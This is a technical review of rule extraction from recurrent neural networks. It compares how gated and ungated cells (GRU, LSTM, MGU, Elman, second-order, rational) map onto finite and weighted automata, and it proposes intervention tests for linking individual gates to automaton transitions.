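The 15 context-free languages need a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack for storing symbols. The stack can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states covers every case. Muškardin and colleagues labelled the hidden vectors in three ways: by the automaton's state alone, by the state and the height of the stack, and by the state and the symbol on top of the stack.

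Clustering mostly failed under all three sets of labels. K-means with eight times the reference number of clusters was perfect for 16 of the 600 networks with either kind of stack information in the labels (2.6 per cent, according to the paper) and for 10 without it. Logistic regression separated the labels perfectly in 5 to 7 per cent of the networks. The mean weighted ambiguity under k-means was 0.23 to 0.25, higher than in the three-cluster example that lost the language entirely.

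All 600 networks were more than 80 per cent accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with ambiguity (−0.01), so better training would probably not have reduced the ambiguity. Muškardin and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, though they acknowledge this is an extrapolation. If they are right, the two clusters that Hou and Zhou used for film reviews can describe only a small part of what those networks did.

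### Why the GRU did well here and badly before

On the regular languages, GRUs had the lowest ambiguity of the four kinds of network, and Elman networks with ReLU had the highest. With $k = 8n$, k-means was perfect for at least 75 per cent of the GRUs and at most 53 per cent of the other networks.

Muškardin and colleagues also report that two linear methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, both separated the states perfectly in 88 per cent of GRUs, but the number of GRUs is uncertain. It is 313 in the 2023 version and 346 in the 2024 version, while the number with perfect separation is 278 in both. That is 89 per cent of 313 but 80 per cent of 346. GRUs have the highest success rate with either total, because linear discriminant analysis succeeded on at most 72 per cent of the other networks.

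The difference in measures can't explain why most of Hou and Zhou's GRUs failed on the three-zeros language even with 200 clusters. For this language, $k = 8n$ gives 32 clusters. If that clustering had been perfect, LISOR would have produced a correct automaton from an accurate network.

The number of layers is a more plausible explanation for the GRU's failure. LISOR recorded only one of the three layers, while two thirds of the networks that Muškardin and colleagues trained had a single layer, which in a GRU holds the whole state. But Hou and Zhou's MGUs also had three layers, and most of them needed few clusters. The extra layers could explain the failure only if GRUs rely on their lower layers more than MGUs do, which nobody has tested.

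Poor training is the most likely cause. Hou and Zhou's networks had not mastered the task, and ambiguity rises as accuracy falls. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of cell on all seven Tomita grammars until every network classified its training strings perfectly. On the three-zeros language, which Hou and Zhou also used, the automata extracted from every kind of cell, including the GRU, were close to 100 per cent accurate by the time $k$ reached 15. So a small, accurate automaton can be extracted from a GRU trained on this language. But these networks also had a single hidden layer, so the result does not fully separate the effect of training from that of depth.

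### Harder languages and cells without gates

The same study gives the fairest comparison of cells, because its networks for each language have roughly the same number of weights. Wang and colleagues compared Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs and two other cells that have no gates in the sense used here. For each cell and language, they trained ten networks and extracted an automaton from each with every $k$ from 3 to 15, which makes 130 extractions.

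One of the two further cells is the second-order network, which has a separate weight matrix for each input symbol:

$$h_t = \phi(W_{x_t} h_{t-1}).$$

For binary strings, a second-order cell applies one matrix to its state when it reads a 0 and another when it reads a 1, much as an automaton's table has one column of next states for each symbol. A multiplicative integration cell approximates this with fewer weights. It computes one vector from the symbol and one from the old state, then multiplies them component by component.

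The cells differed mainly on the fifth and sixth grammars, where changing a single symbol can always change whether a string is accepted. In the fifth, for instance, a string must have an even number of each symbol, so changing any 0 to a 1 in an accepted string makes it unacceptable. On these two grammars, only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks yielded correct automata, while LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks did not.

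Wang and colleagues suggest that gates might work as decoders, which would let a network use states that are not separated in space. K-means would then miss those states. But k-means also failed on Elman networks, which have no gates. The results of Muškardin and colleagues are also evidence against the decoder idea as a general explanation, since flat boundaries separated the states in most of their GRUs.

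A limit of 15 clusters may be a simpler explanation. The minimal automaton for the fifth grammar has $n = 4$ states, so 15 clusters is fewer than $4n$, and even with $4n$ clusters k-means gave a perfect clustering for only 32 per cent of the regular-language networks. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a correct automaton for this grammar from a perfect clustering with $k = 4n = 16$. For LSTMs, a further problem is that Wang and colleagues appear to have clustered the hidden state without the cell state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav recovered the fifth grammar from GRUs with $L^*$, so the networks themselves can learn it.

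The second-order network did well again in a larger study. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained 3,600 networks on the Tomita grammars and four languages of balanced brackets, with ten random initialisations per setting. On the sixth Tomita grammar, the second-order networks had the same accuracy with every initialisation, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 16 percentage points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for networks with multiplicative integration.

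On the bracket languages, GRUs were the most accurate networks, but clustering gave better automata from second-order networks across most sizes. The type of network that learns a language best therefore does not always give the best automaton. Second-order networks, which have no gates, can also give large automata. Four states are enough for the fifth Tomita grammar, but the largest automata that Dave and colleagues extracted for it with $L^*$ had more than 200 states for LSTMs, GRUs and second-order networks alike.

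C. Lee Giles is an author of both comparisons and had worked on second-order networks since 1989, so a replication by another group would be useful.

### When networks merge states

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) got a less favourable result than the 91 per cent for logistic regression. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and tried to predict the automaton's state from the hidden vector. Accuracy was generally not high and fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear methods did no better than linear ones, so the errors did not come from using linear boundaries between states.

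Merging some of the automaton's states into groups improved accuracy. A simple algorithm tried every pair of states, merged the pair that improved prediction most, and repeated. It usually needed only a few merges to reach 90 per cent accuracy. In a language of simplified email addresses, the first merges joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the algorithm tended to merge states that stand for the same position in the string.

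A network that makes no mistakes must also distinguish the states within each of these groups. Any two states of a minimal automaton differ on at least one continuation, so a network that gave them the same vector would misclassify some string. Either the networks made such mistakes, or they kept the states apart by differences too small for the classifiers to use. Michalenko and colleagues trained on 1,000 strings per language, compared with 50,000 in the later study, so it is plausible that their networks had not fully learned the languages. Muškardin and colleagues describe the networks as Elman networks, which have no gates. If that is right, gates did not cause the merging.

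### Whether gates make extraction harder

Ginn and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that accurate automata are far more difficult to extract from gated networks, but they trained only Elman networks and so did not test this themselves. They extracted transducers, which are finite automata that also produce output, for tasks such as adding grammatical endings to words. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer was as accurate on new words as a hand-built one (86.5 per cent), but it had 280 states instead of 30. Elman networks can thus give useful results on real data, but gated networks might have done equally well.

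The evidence they cite is weaker than their statement. In the first source, a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the gated cells did worse than second-order networks, but Elman networks also failed on the hardest grammars. The tanh version of the Elman network had the lowest success rates on most of the seven grammars. In the second, Hou and Zhou extracted smaller automata from gated MGUs than from ungated SRNs. The third, by Weiss and colleagues, is about which languages networks of finite precision can recognise.

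### What follows for the number of gates

The four comparisons use different measures, and their rankings do not follow the number of gates, given here in brackets:

| Study | What it compared | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhou, three-zeros language | clusters needed for 70% accuracy | MGU (1) | GRU (2) |
| Muškardin and colleagues, regular languages | weighted ambiguity | GRU (2) | Elman with ReLU (0) |
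| Wang and colleagues, Tomita grammars | share of extracted automata that were correct | second-order (0) | Elman with tanh (0) |
| Dave and colleagues, bracket languages | variation in the accuracy of $L^*$ automata | second-order (0) | GRU (2) and multiplicative integration (0) |

Cells without gates appear at both the top and the bottom of the rankings, and so does the GRU, so "the less the better" does not hold as a general rule. The claim that a network needs a gate has some support when the alternative is an Elman network, which came last in two of the four studies. But second-order networks show that adding a gate is not the only way to improve on an Elman network. In both second-order networks and gated cells, the current symbol can change how the network multiplies its old state, and this may matter more than the number of gates.

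The range of the state values may also matter. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that the states of ReLU networks cluster badly because their values have no upper limit. An LSTM's cell state can also grow from step to step, while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. That could help explain why GRUs clustered better than LSTMs, but not why GRUs clustered better than Elman networks with tanh, whose states have the same limits.

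The MGU's state has these limits too, and its result on the three-zeros language remains the best evidence for a single gate. Adding the MGU to the regular-language experiments of Muškardin and colleagues would mean training 354 more networks, two at each of three sizes for each of 59 languages. That would be modest work, since all their experiments took about 40 hours on a laptop.

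## How gates can carry out an automaton's transitions

Whoever chooses the weights of a hand-built network knows what each gate does. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four such LSTMs to test attribution methods, which score how much each input symbol contributed to a network's answer. Two of them solve the same task with forget gates that do opposite things.

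### An LSTM that simulates any automaton

One of Hao's recipes turns any deterministic automaton into an LSTM with one hidden unit for each state-symbol pair. The three-zeros automaton has four states and two symbols, so its LSTM has eight hidden units. After each symbol, only the unit $(q, s)$ is active, where $q$ is the state the automaton has just reached and $s$ is the symbol it has just read.

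Suppose the automaton is in state $q'$ and the next symbol is $s_t$. The LSTM must activate the unit $(\delta(q', s_t), s_t)$ and switch off all the others. The candidate marks every unit that has the right symbol:

$$\tilde c_t(q,s) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } s = s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The input gate holds the transition table:

$$i_t(q,s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta(q', s) = q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

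The forget gate is always 0 and the output gate always 1, which leaves

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t).$$

The product is non-zero only for the unit with $s = s_t$ and $q = \delta(q', s_t)$, which is the one that should be active.

The candidate depends only on the current symbol, and Hao sets $v = \tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The input gate has to get $q'$ from $h_{t-1}$. Its bias $b(q,s)$ is $m$ if the automaton goes from its start state to $q$ on reading $s$, and $-m$ otherwise, with $m = 50$. The bias alone sets the gate for the first symbol, when $h_0$ is all zeros. The weight from unit $(q', s')$ to the gate of unit $(q, s)$ is $m - b(q,s)$ if $\delta(q', s) = q$, and $-m - b(q,s)$ otherwise. If the active unit had the value 1, the bias would cancel and the sum inside the sigmoid would be exactly $m$ or $-m$. Its value is actually $\tanh(0.76) \approx 0.64$, so some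 of the bias remains, but the sum is still at least 14 or at most −14, which puts the gate within a millionth of 1 or 0.

On the input 1000 the three-zeros automaton goes $q_0 \to q_0 \to q_1 \to q_2 \to q_3$. The gates take these values:

| | Step 1 (reads 1) | Step 2 (reads 0) | Step 3 (reads 0) | Step 4 (reads 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the symbol | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
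| Input gate of $(q_0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate of $(q_0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input gate of $(q_1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate of $(q_1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate of $(q_2, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input gate of $(q_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate of $(q_3, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input gate of $(q_3, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget gate, all units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
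| Output gate, all units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active unit afterwards | $(q_0, 1)$ | $(q_1, 0)$ | $(q_2, 0)$ | $(q_3, 0)$ |

At every step the input gate opens for two units, one for each arrow that leaves the current state, and the candidate selects the arrow that matches the input symbol. The input gate has the same values at steps 1 and 2 even though the symbols differ, because it depends only on the state before the symbol is read.

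If the string continues with a 1, the input gate opens for $(q_3, 0)$ and $(q_3, 1)$, and the network activates $(q_3, 1)$. The forget gate is at 0 and erases the cell at every step, but the network rewrites the cell's contents each time, so the record that three zeros have occurred survives however long the string is.

Only five of the eight units can become active, since no arrow labelled 0 leads to $q_0$ and no arrow labelled 1 leads to $q_1$ or $q_2$. Counting the all-zero starting vector, the network has six possible hidden states (ignoring rounding), and minimisation would reduce them to four. The classifier compares the total activity of the accepting units with that of the rejecting units. Both totals are 0 on the empty string, so the classifier also needs a rule for ties.

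Hao adapted this scheme from Korsky and Berwick's *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), which uses the same units in a simple recurrent network with ReLU and no gates. Each unit receives 1 if its symbol is the current one and another 1 if an arrow for that symbol leads from the old state to the unit's own state. A bias of −1 then leaves a positive value only in the unit that received both. The subtraction has the same effect as multiplying by the input gate in Hao's LSTM, so a network can carry out an automaton's transitions without gates.

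### Two networks for one task

Hao's other recipe uses the cell state as a set of counters. Each recipe produces a network that decides whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains at least one of the pairs ab, bc, cd and dc. The letters of a pair must appear in that order but need not be adjacent, so acb contains ab.

The minimal automaton for this task has nine states. Before a pair occurs, it only has to track which of the letters b, c and d would complete one. This takes eight states, because all eight combinations can arise. The ninth state is for strings that already contain a pair. With one unit for each combination of state and letter, the automaton network needs 36 units.

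The counter network has seven counters. Four of them count the occurrences of each letter. The fifth counts every b that comes after an a, the sixth every c that comes after a b or a d, and the seventh every d that comes after a c. After the string aaabbc, the counters are at 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, all multiplied by a constant $v$. The network accepts the string if the sum of the last three counters is large enough.

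| | Automaton network | Counter network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 36 | 7 |
| Forget gate | always 0 | always 1 |
| Input gate | opens for the arrows that leave the current state | always open for the four letter counters; opens for a pair counter once a suitable earlier letter has occurred |
| Output gate | always 1 | always 1 |
| Memory after acb | one active unit | four non-zero counters |

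Both networks solve the task perfectly, so they share the same nine-state minimal automaton. But on every transition, the forget gate is 0 in one network and 1 in the other. The automaton alone therefore doesn't determine what a gate does. It specifies which strings the network must treat differently, and the gates can keep those strings apart by rewriting the memory at every step or by never erasing it.

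In one experiment, Hao replaces a letter of the input with a vector of zeros, which affects the two networks differently. The zero vector makes the candidate 0, so neither network writes anything at that step. The automaton network still erases its cell, which returns it to the start state, but the counter network keeps its counts. If a zero vector replaces the c in acb, the counter network still outputs yes because it has counted the a and the b, while the automaton network outputs no because it has erased the a. The automaton has no arrow for a zero vector, so it can't be used to predict either result.

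Attribution scores also differ between the networks. Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until no pair remained, and recorded the percentage of the string removed. A good attribution method should need few removals. With integrated gradients, one of the five methods tested, the average was 47.5 per cent for the counter network and 94.9 per cent for the automaton network. The best possible average was 42.7 per cent, and removing letters at random averaged 96.1 per cent.

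The gates help to explain this difference. In the automaton network, an early letter can affect the answer only through later input gates, because the forget gate erases the cell. Those gates are so saturated that a small change in $h$ hardly moves them, and most gradient-based methods gave a non-zero score only to the last letter. In the counter network, a letter that completed a pair stays counted and affects the answer directly. Gradient descent relies on the same derivatives, so it would probably struggle to find the automaton network's solution on tasks with long gaps. A hand-built network shows that gates can work this way, but it doesn't show that training would make them do so.

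How sharply a gate switches can also depend on weights outside the gate. The input gate of the counter for ab computes $\sigma(100\,h_{\mathrm{a}} - 50)$, where $h_{\mathrm{a}}$ is the hidden value of the counter for a. After a single a, $h_{\mathrm{a}}$ is $\tanh(\tanh(u))$, where $u$ is a weight in the candidate. With $u = 0.7$, which Hao used for the main network, $h_{\mathrm{a}}$ is 0.54 and the gate opens to 0.98. With $u = 0.6$, $h_{\mathrm{a}}$ is 0.49 and the gate opens only to 0.28. At this setting, Hao lists a score of 0.151 for the answer yes on accb, while the formula for the answer no gives about 0.25. The network would therefore fail to detect the pair ab, although Hao says that all the networks in that comparison give identical classifications.

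### Gates that manage a stack

Giving each pair of state and symbol its own unit is impractical for many automata because they have too many states. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study strings of correctly nested brackets with $k$ types of bracket and at most $m$ open at once. The limit on depth makes the language regular. With two types and a depth of three, an automaton needs 15 states for the possible lists of open brackets and one more for strings that have broken the rules. Hao's recipe would use 64 units for these 16 states and four symbols, while the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand uses six.

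Its cell state is a stack with three slots of two units each. An opening bracket goes into the lowest free slot, and a closing bracket clears the highest occupied one. On the string ( [ ] ) the gates of the three slots, from the bottom up, take these values:

| Symbol read | Open brackets before | Input gate | Forget gate | Open brackets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | none | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ( |
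| [ | ( | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ( [ |
| ] | ( [ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | ( |
| ) | ( | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

Here the forget gate keeps everything on an opening bracket and deletes on a closing one, which is closer to what its name suggests. The output gate hides every slot below the top of the stack, so only the most recent open bracket appears in $h$. The other gates use this to find the slot they must fill or clear. An automaton has no counterpart to this hiding because its state is a single label with no hidden part.

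Hao also built a stack to predict the next closing bracket, and used the gates in yet another way. The top item always occupies the same unit, whose forget gate is always shut, and the output gate is always open. The stack uses seven units for a depth of three. Both networks must store the same list of open brackets, but Hao's moves items in and out of a fixed top position, while the other leaves them in place and moves the top.

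Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their theory recommends. For 128 types of bracket and a depth of five, this size is 100 units, while the number of possible lists of open brackets is more than 34 billion. Across all the sizes they tried, the networks' error in closing brackets was below $10^{-4}$ after training on 20 million symbols. A network with 100 units cannot have one unit per state and symbol, so these LSTMs must have stored the brackets more compactly. The experiment measured predictions rather than gate values, so it doesn't show whether the trained gates worked like the hand-built ones.

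### Gates that never move

The networks of Hao and of Hewitt and colleagues all give the gates the leading part. Except in Hao's stack network, the candidate depends only on the current symbol, so the old hidden state can influence the new one only through the gates. The opposite arrangement is also possible. If a GRU's update and reset gates both stay at 1, its equations reduce to

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h),$$

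which is the SRN. The same happens in an MGU whose single gate stays at 1. Large positive biases are enough to hold the gates there.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, proved that SRNs can recognise every regular language. The proof scales up all the weights until every unit behaves like a switch, and in this limit SRNs and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages. For any automaton, there is therefore a GRU that carries out its transitions with gates that have no effect. An extraction could recover the automaton perfectly from this GRU, but the gate values would be the same for every transition. Only the gate values can show whether training has produced such a network.

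### When the forget gate is the weight of an arrow

In some recurrent networks, the match between a gate and an automaton is exact. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, start from a simplified cell in which the gate and the new content depend only on the current symbol:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + b_f), \qquad u_t = g(W_u x_t + b_u),$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot u_t.$$

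The function $g$ can be tanh or the identity. As in an LSTM, a forget gate of 1 keeps the old value, but here the first line does not contain $h_{t-1}$ or $c_{t-1}$.

The matching machine is a weighted automaton, which gives each string a numerical score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every arrow has a weight for each symbol. Several arrows for the same symbol can leave one state, so a string can have many paths. The score of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the score of a string is the sum of the scores of all its paths that end in a final state. States can have weights too, but here those are only 0 or 1.

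For one unit of the simplified cell, two states are enough. Every path starts in a waiting state, which has an arrow back to itself with weight 1. At some step $j$ the path moves to a holding state, and that arrow has weight $(1 - f_j)u_j$. The path then stays in the holding state, whose own loop has weight $f_k$ at each later step $k$. Adding up the paths gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} (1 - f_j)\,u_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k,$$

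which is also what one gets by expanding the network's equation from $c_0 = 0$. The forget gate is the weight of the loop on the holding state.

Take a unit with $f = 0.9$ and $u = 0$ when it reads a 0, and $f = 0.2$ and $u = 1$ when it reads a 1. On the string 101 its value goes from 0.8 to 0.72 to 0.944. The automaton has three paths:

| Path moves to the holding state at | Score |
|---|---|
| step 1 (reads 1) | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144 |
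| step 2 (reads 0) | 0 × 0.2 = 0 |
| step 3 (reads 1) | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.944 |

No clustering is involved, and the match holds for every string, including when the gate is far from 0 and 1. In this kind of cell, the gate's role also follows from the unit's values. If $c(x)$ is the value after a string $x$, and $xs$ is that string followed by the symbol $s$, then the equation for the cell gives

$$f(s) = \frac{c(xs) - c(s)}{c(x)}$$

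for any $x$ with $c(x) \neq 0$. In the example, $c(1) = 0.8$, $c(10) = 0.72$ and $c(0) = 0$, so the forget gate for the symbol 0 must be $0.72/0.8 = 0.9$. This is the opposite of Hao's pair of networks, where two different forget gates fitted the same behaviour. But it requires the unit's numerical values, and a list of accepted and rejected strings would not be enough.

The states of this automaton differ from those that LISOR or $L^*$ looks for. Here the hidden vector contains the total score of the paths, one number for each unit's own automaton, whereas in a deterministic automaton extracted from a network, the hidden vector represents the automaton's current state. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) points out the same difference between its own construction, in which the hidden state tracks the automaton's current state, and that of Peng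 and colleagues.

### Networks built this way

Peng and colleagues call a recurrence rational if weighted automata can compute every unit's value. Several published cells are rational, including the simple recurrent unit, whose designers removed the gates' dependence on the previous state to make the network faster. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) is also rational, although its gates can read a window of several recent symbols. Its automata are much larger because their states have to record the window. With a two-word window and a vocabulary of 10,000, the construction needs about 20,000 states per unit, too many for anyone to work out the gate's role from a diagram.

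A recurrence can also be rational without any gate. The input switched affine network multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol and adds a vector. It resembles the second-order networks in the earlier comparisons, but has no nonlinear function. The matrix entries become the weights of the automaton's transitions.

Removing feedback into the gates doesn't necessarily make a network worse in practice. On the Penn TreeBank, a rational network with the two-state automaton and 10 million weights had a perplexity of 69.2, compared with 71.4 for an LSTM with 24 million. Peng and colleagues took the LSTM's figure from another paper and note that careful tuning can make LSTMs much better, so the comparison is weak evidence that the rational network has an advantage.

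In *RNN Architecture Learning with Sparse Regularization*, Dodge, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) used the link to automata to explain trained networks. Their automata had up to five states and matched phrases of up to four words in product reviews. They trained the networks with a penalty that pushed the weights of unneeded states towards zero, then deleted those states. One network shrank from 24 automata to three and still classified 88 per cent of test reviews correctly, 0.6 percentage points below the average of the five models they compared it with. They could show what the whole network responded to by listing the phrases with the highest and lowest scores. One automaton responded to phrases such as "not worth it" at the end of a review.

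Two of the three automata preferred phrases near the end, possibly because of their loops. The first loop has weight 1, so words before a match do not affect its score. The last loop has a weight below 1, so it follows from the equations that every word after a match reduces the score. Dodge and colleagues note that the preference may also come from the data, since many reviews end with a summary. They suggest fixing the last loop's weight at 1 to remove the penalty, but do not report trying it.

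### Why feedback breaks the match

An ordinary LSTM or GRU computes its gates from $h_{t-1}$ as well as $x_t$. The forget gate might therefore be 0.9 when the network reads a 0 after one string and 0.3 when it reads a 0 after another. A weighted automaton needs one fixed weight for each arrow and symbol. Splitting the holding state into several, one for each value of $h$, solves this only if $h$ takes finitely many values.

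Peng and colleagues suspected that SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs are not rational but did not prove it. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) studied saturated networks, in which every gate is exactly 0 or 1. They showed that the saturated LSTM is not rational, but the saturated SRN and GRU are.

Their proof for the LSTM uses a single unit that reads strings of a's followed by b's. The forget and output gates are always open. The candidate is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, and the input gate shuts only when the symbol is b and $h_{t-1} = 0$. The unit therefore counts up on each a and down on each b but stops at zero. After $i$ a's and $j$ b's its value is $\max(i - j, 0)$:

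| | no b | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A weighted automaton with $n$ states summarises each string of a's in $n$ numbers, one per state, and every entry in that string's row of the table is a weighted sum of them. If such an automaton produced these values, at most $n$ rows could be linearly independent, so the table would have rank at most $n$. But each further a adds a row with a non-zero entry in a column where all earlier rows have 0. The rank therefore grows without limit, and no finite number of states is enough.

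If the input gate stayed open instead of depending on $h$, the value would be $i - j$. The table of these values has rank two at any size, and a two-state weighted automaton produces it. The two units differ only in whether the gate can respond when the memory reaches zero.

Feedback into a gate does not always have this effect. In Hao's counter network, the input gate of the counter for ab depends on whether the counter for a is above zero. The counter for a never goes down, so the gate depends only on whether an a has occurred, which one extra state can record. Merrill and colleagues prove that counting is rational whenever the updates depend only on the current symbol and a finite state. Counting stops being rational in their example because the gate depends on a count that can return to zero after any number of steps.

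A saturated GRU has only finitely many hidden states, so splitting states works for it. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) states that on strings of length $n$, a saturated GRU needs a constant number of bits of memory, while a saturated LSTM needs a number that grows with $\log n$ because it can count. However, in the automaton that Merrill and colleagues construct for the finite case, every arrow has weight 1, and the value of the unit is attached to the final state. The update gate affects which state an arrow leads to but is no longer the weight of any arrow.

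These proofs don't cover GRUs whose gates take intermediate values. Merrill and colleagues left such unsaturated networks to future work, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary trained GRU is rational.

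## How to match a trained network's gates to its automaton

No published study appears to have matched the individual gates of a trained network to the transitions of an automaton extracted from it. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) comes closest. It averages gate values separately for different input symbols but does not extract an automaton. The procedure below is therefore not an established standard. It follows from the definitions of a gate and a transition, and its controls are like those in studies of other networks.

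### Grouping gate values by transition

The procedure takes a trained network, an automaton with high fidelity to it, and a set of strings, and runs each string through both. At every step, it records the network's gate values and labels them with the pair $(q, s)$, where $q$ is the automaton's current state and $s$ is the symbol it reads. This pair identifies the arrow the automaton follows. The procedure leaves out any string with a prefix on which the network and the automaton give different verdicts, because that string's labels may be wrong.

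Random strings follow some arrows much more often than others. In the earlier example with all 16 strings of length four, 20 of the 64 steps follow the arrow from $q_0$ to $q_1$, but only three follow the arrow from $q_2$ to $q_3$. It is better to choose strings so that every arrow occurs equally often, for instance 100 times.

The variance of a gate value over all $N$ steps then splits into two parts:

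$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (g_t - \bar g)^2 = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}(\bar g_a - \bar g)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (g_t - \bar g_{a(t)})^2.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gate value at step $t$, $\bar g$ is its overall average, $a(t)$ is the arrow that the automaton takes at step $t$, and $\bar g_a$ is the average over the $n_a$ steps on arrow $a$. The first term on the right-hand side is the variance between arrows, and the second is the variance within them. If the gate depended only on the arrow, all the variance would be between arrows.

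The GRU unit from the earlier example records whether three zeros have occurred. Suppose its update gate averages 0.95 on the arrow from $q_2$ to $q_3$ and 0.05 on the other seven, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each. Differences between arrows then account for 97 per cent of the variance. But they would account for 99 per cent in a gate that averaged 0.95 on every 0 and 0.05 on every 1, even though that gate does not depend on the state. The values therefore need to be grouped by symbol alone as well. The symbol accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in that gate, but only 14 per cent in the recording unit's gate.

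Chance also raises the score when there are many arrows and few steps. With $K$ arrows and $N$ steps, random labels would account for $(K-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance on average. That is 11 per cent for eight arrows and 64 steps, but less than 1 per cent for 800 steps.

A network with random weights is another useful control. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and estimated the transition probabilities from clusters of internal vectors. When the symbols made the states easy to identify, the estimates from untrained transformers were almost as good as those from trained ones (the average divergence from the true probabilities was 0.120 for untrained transformers and 0.114 for trained ones). An untrained GRU also computes its gates from the symbol and the old state, so its gate values will differ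 somewhat between the automaton's arrows.

### Self-loops and changes of state

The update gate of a GRU unit should be near 0 on self-loops and near 1 on arrows that change what the unit stores, but the unit's movement also depends on the candidate:

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

Fan and colleagues derive that the gradient for the gate at each step is proportional to the difference between the candidate and the old value. Training therefore puts hardly any pressure on a gate when the two agree, and a wide spread of gate values on a transition where they agree may be harmless. One should compare both the gate and the movement $h_t - h_{t-1}$ on loops and on changes of state.

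Minimisation can also hide changes of state. If the network has a separate cluster for each pair of state and symbol, reading a 1 after a 0 in $q_3$ moves it from one cluster to another, although the minimal automaton shows a loop. That move could explain an open gate on that step. Repeating the comparison with the unminimised automaton would reveal the move, and a histogram of the gate values on one arrow might also reveal it, if it has two separate peaks.

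### Changing a gate while the network runs

A gate's values can match the automaton's transitions perfectly even if the network doesn't use those values, so testing whether it does requires an intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input (the base) while setting some of its internal variables to the values they would have on another (the source). Here the variable is a gate at one step, and the two inputs are strings that lead to the same automaton state.

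For example, the strings 00 and 1100 both lead to $q_2$. One can run the network on 000 but replace its update gate at the last step with the one it computes at the last step of 11000, leaving everything else unchanged. If the gate needs to depend only on the arrow, the network should still reach $q_3$. One can also clamp the gate to its average for the arrow, preferably computed from strings outside the test.

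Testing continuations is the safer way to check which state the network has reached. The alternative is to see which cluster the new hidden vector falls into, but the intervention may produce a vector unlike any in the clusters. For the three-zeros language, the three continuations in the $L^*$ table are enough. Each should start from a copy of the altered hidden state, with the gates working normally again.

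Clamping the update gate of a GRU to its average $\bar z_a$ changes the new hidden state by exactly

$$(\bar z_a - z_t) \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If the gate hardly varies on that arrow, this change is close to zero and the network cannot fail the test. Using a value from a different arrow is more informative. Suppose we set the recording unit's gate at the third zero to its usual value on the arrow from $q_1$ to $q_2$. The unit then keeps its old value, and the network should wrongly accept the string unless another unit also stores the record. Hao's automaton network would be a good test case, because if its input gate is given the values for $q_1$ when the network reads a 0 in $q_2$, the network should stay in $q_2$ instead of moving to $q_3$.

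As a control, one can clamp the gate to a value drawn at random from those it takes across all the arrows, which keeps it in its usual range. In the example, seven out of eight draws would be near 0.05, so on the arrow from $q_2$ to $q_3$ the network should reach $q_3$ only about one time in eight. If the gate is clamped to that arrow's own average instead, the network should reach $q_3$ almost every time.

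| What the gate does | Average for the arrow | Value from the same arrow after another string | Value from a different arrow | Random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the transition | correct state | correct state | wrong state, which one can predict | often the wrong state |
| Has no effect, or other units can make up for it | correct state | correct state | correct state | correct state |
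| Depends on details that the automaton leaves out, and the network needs them | often the wrong state | often the wrong state | usually the wrong state | usually the wrong state |

A gate that passes the tests with its own arrow's values could belong in either of the top two rows, so those tests mean little unless the random values cause errors. If nothing causes errors, the next step is to clamp several units' gates together, in case they duplicate each other. A constant gate needs a different test, because every swap gives it the value it already had. If a forget gate is always 0, for example, one has to set it to another value, such as 1, to find out whether the network needs it to be 0.

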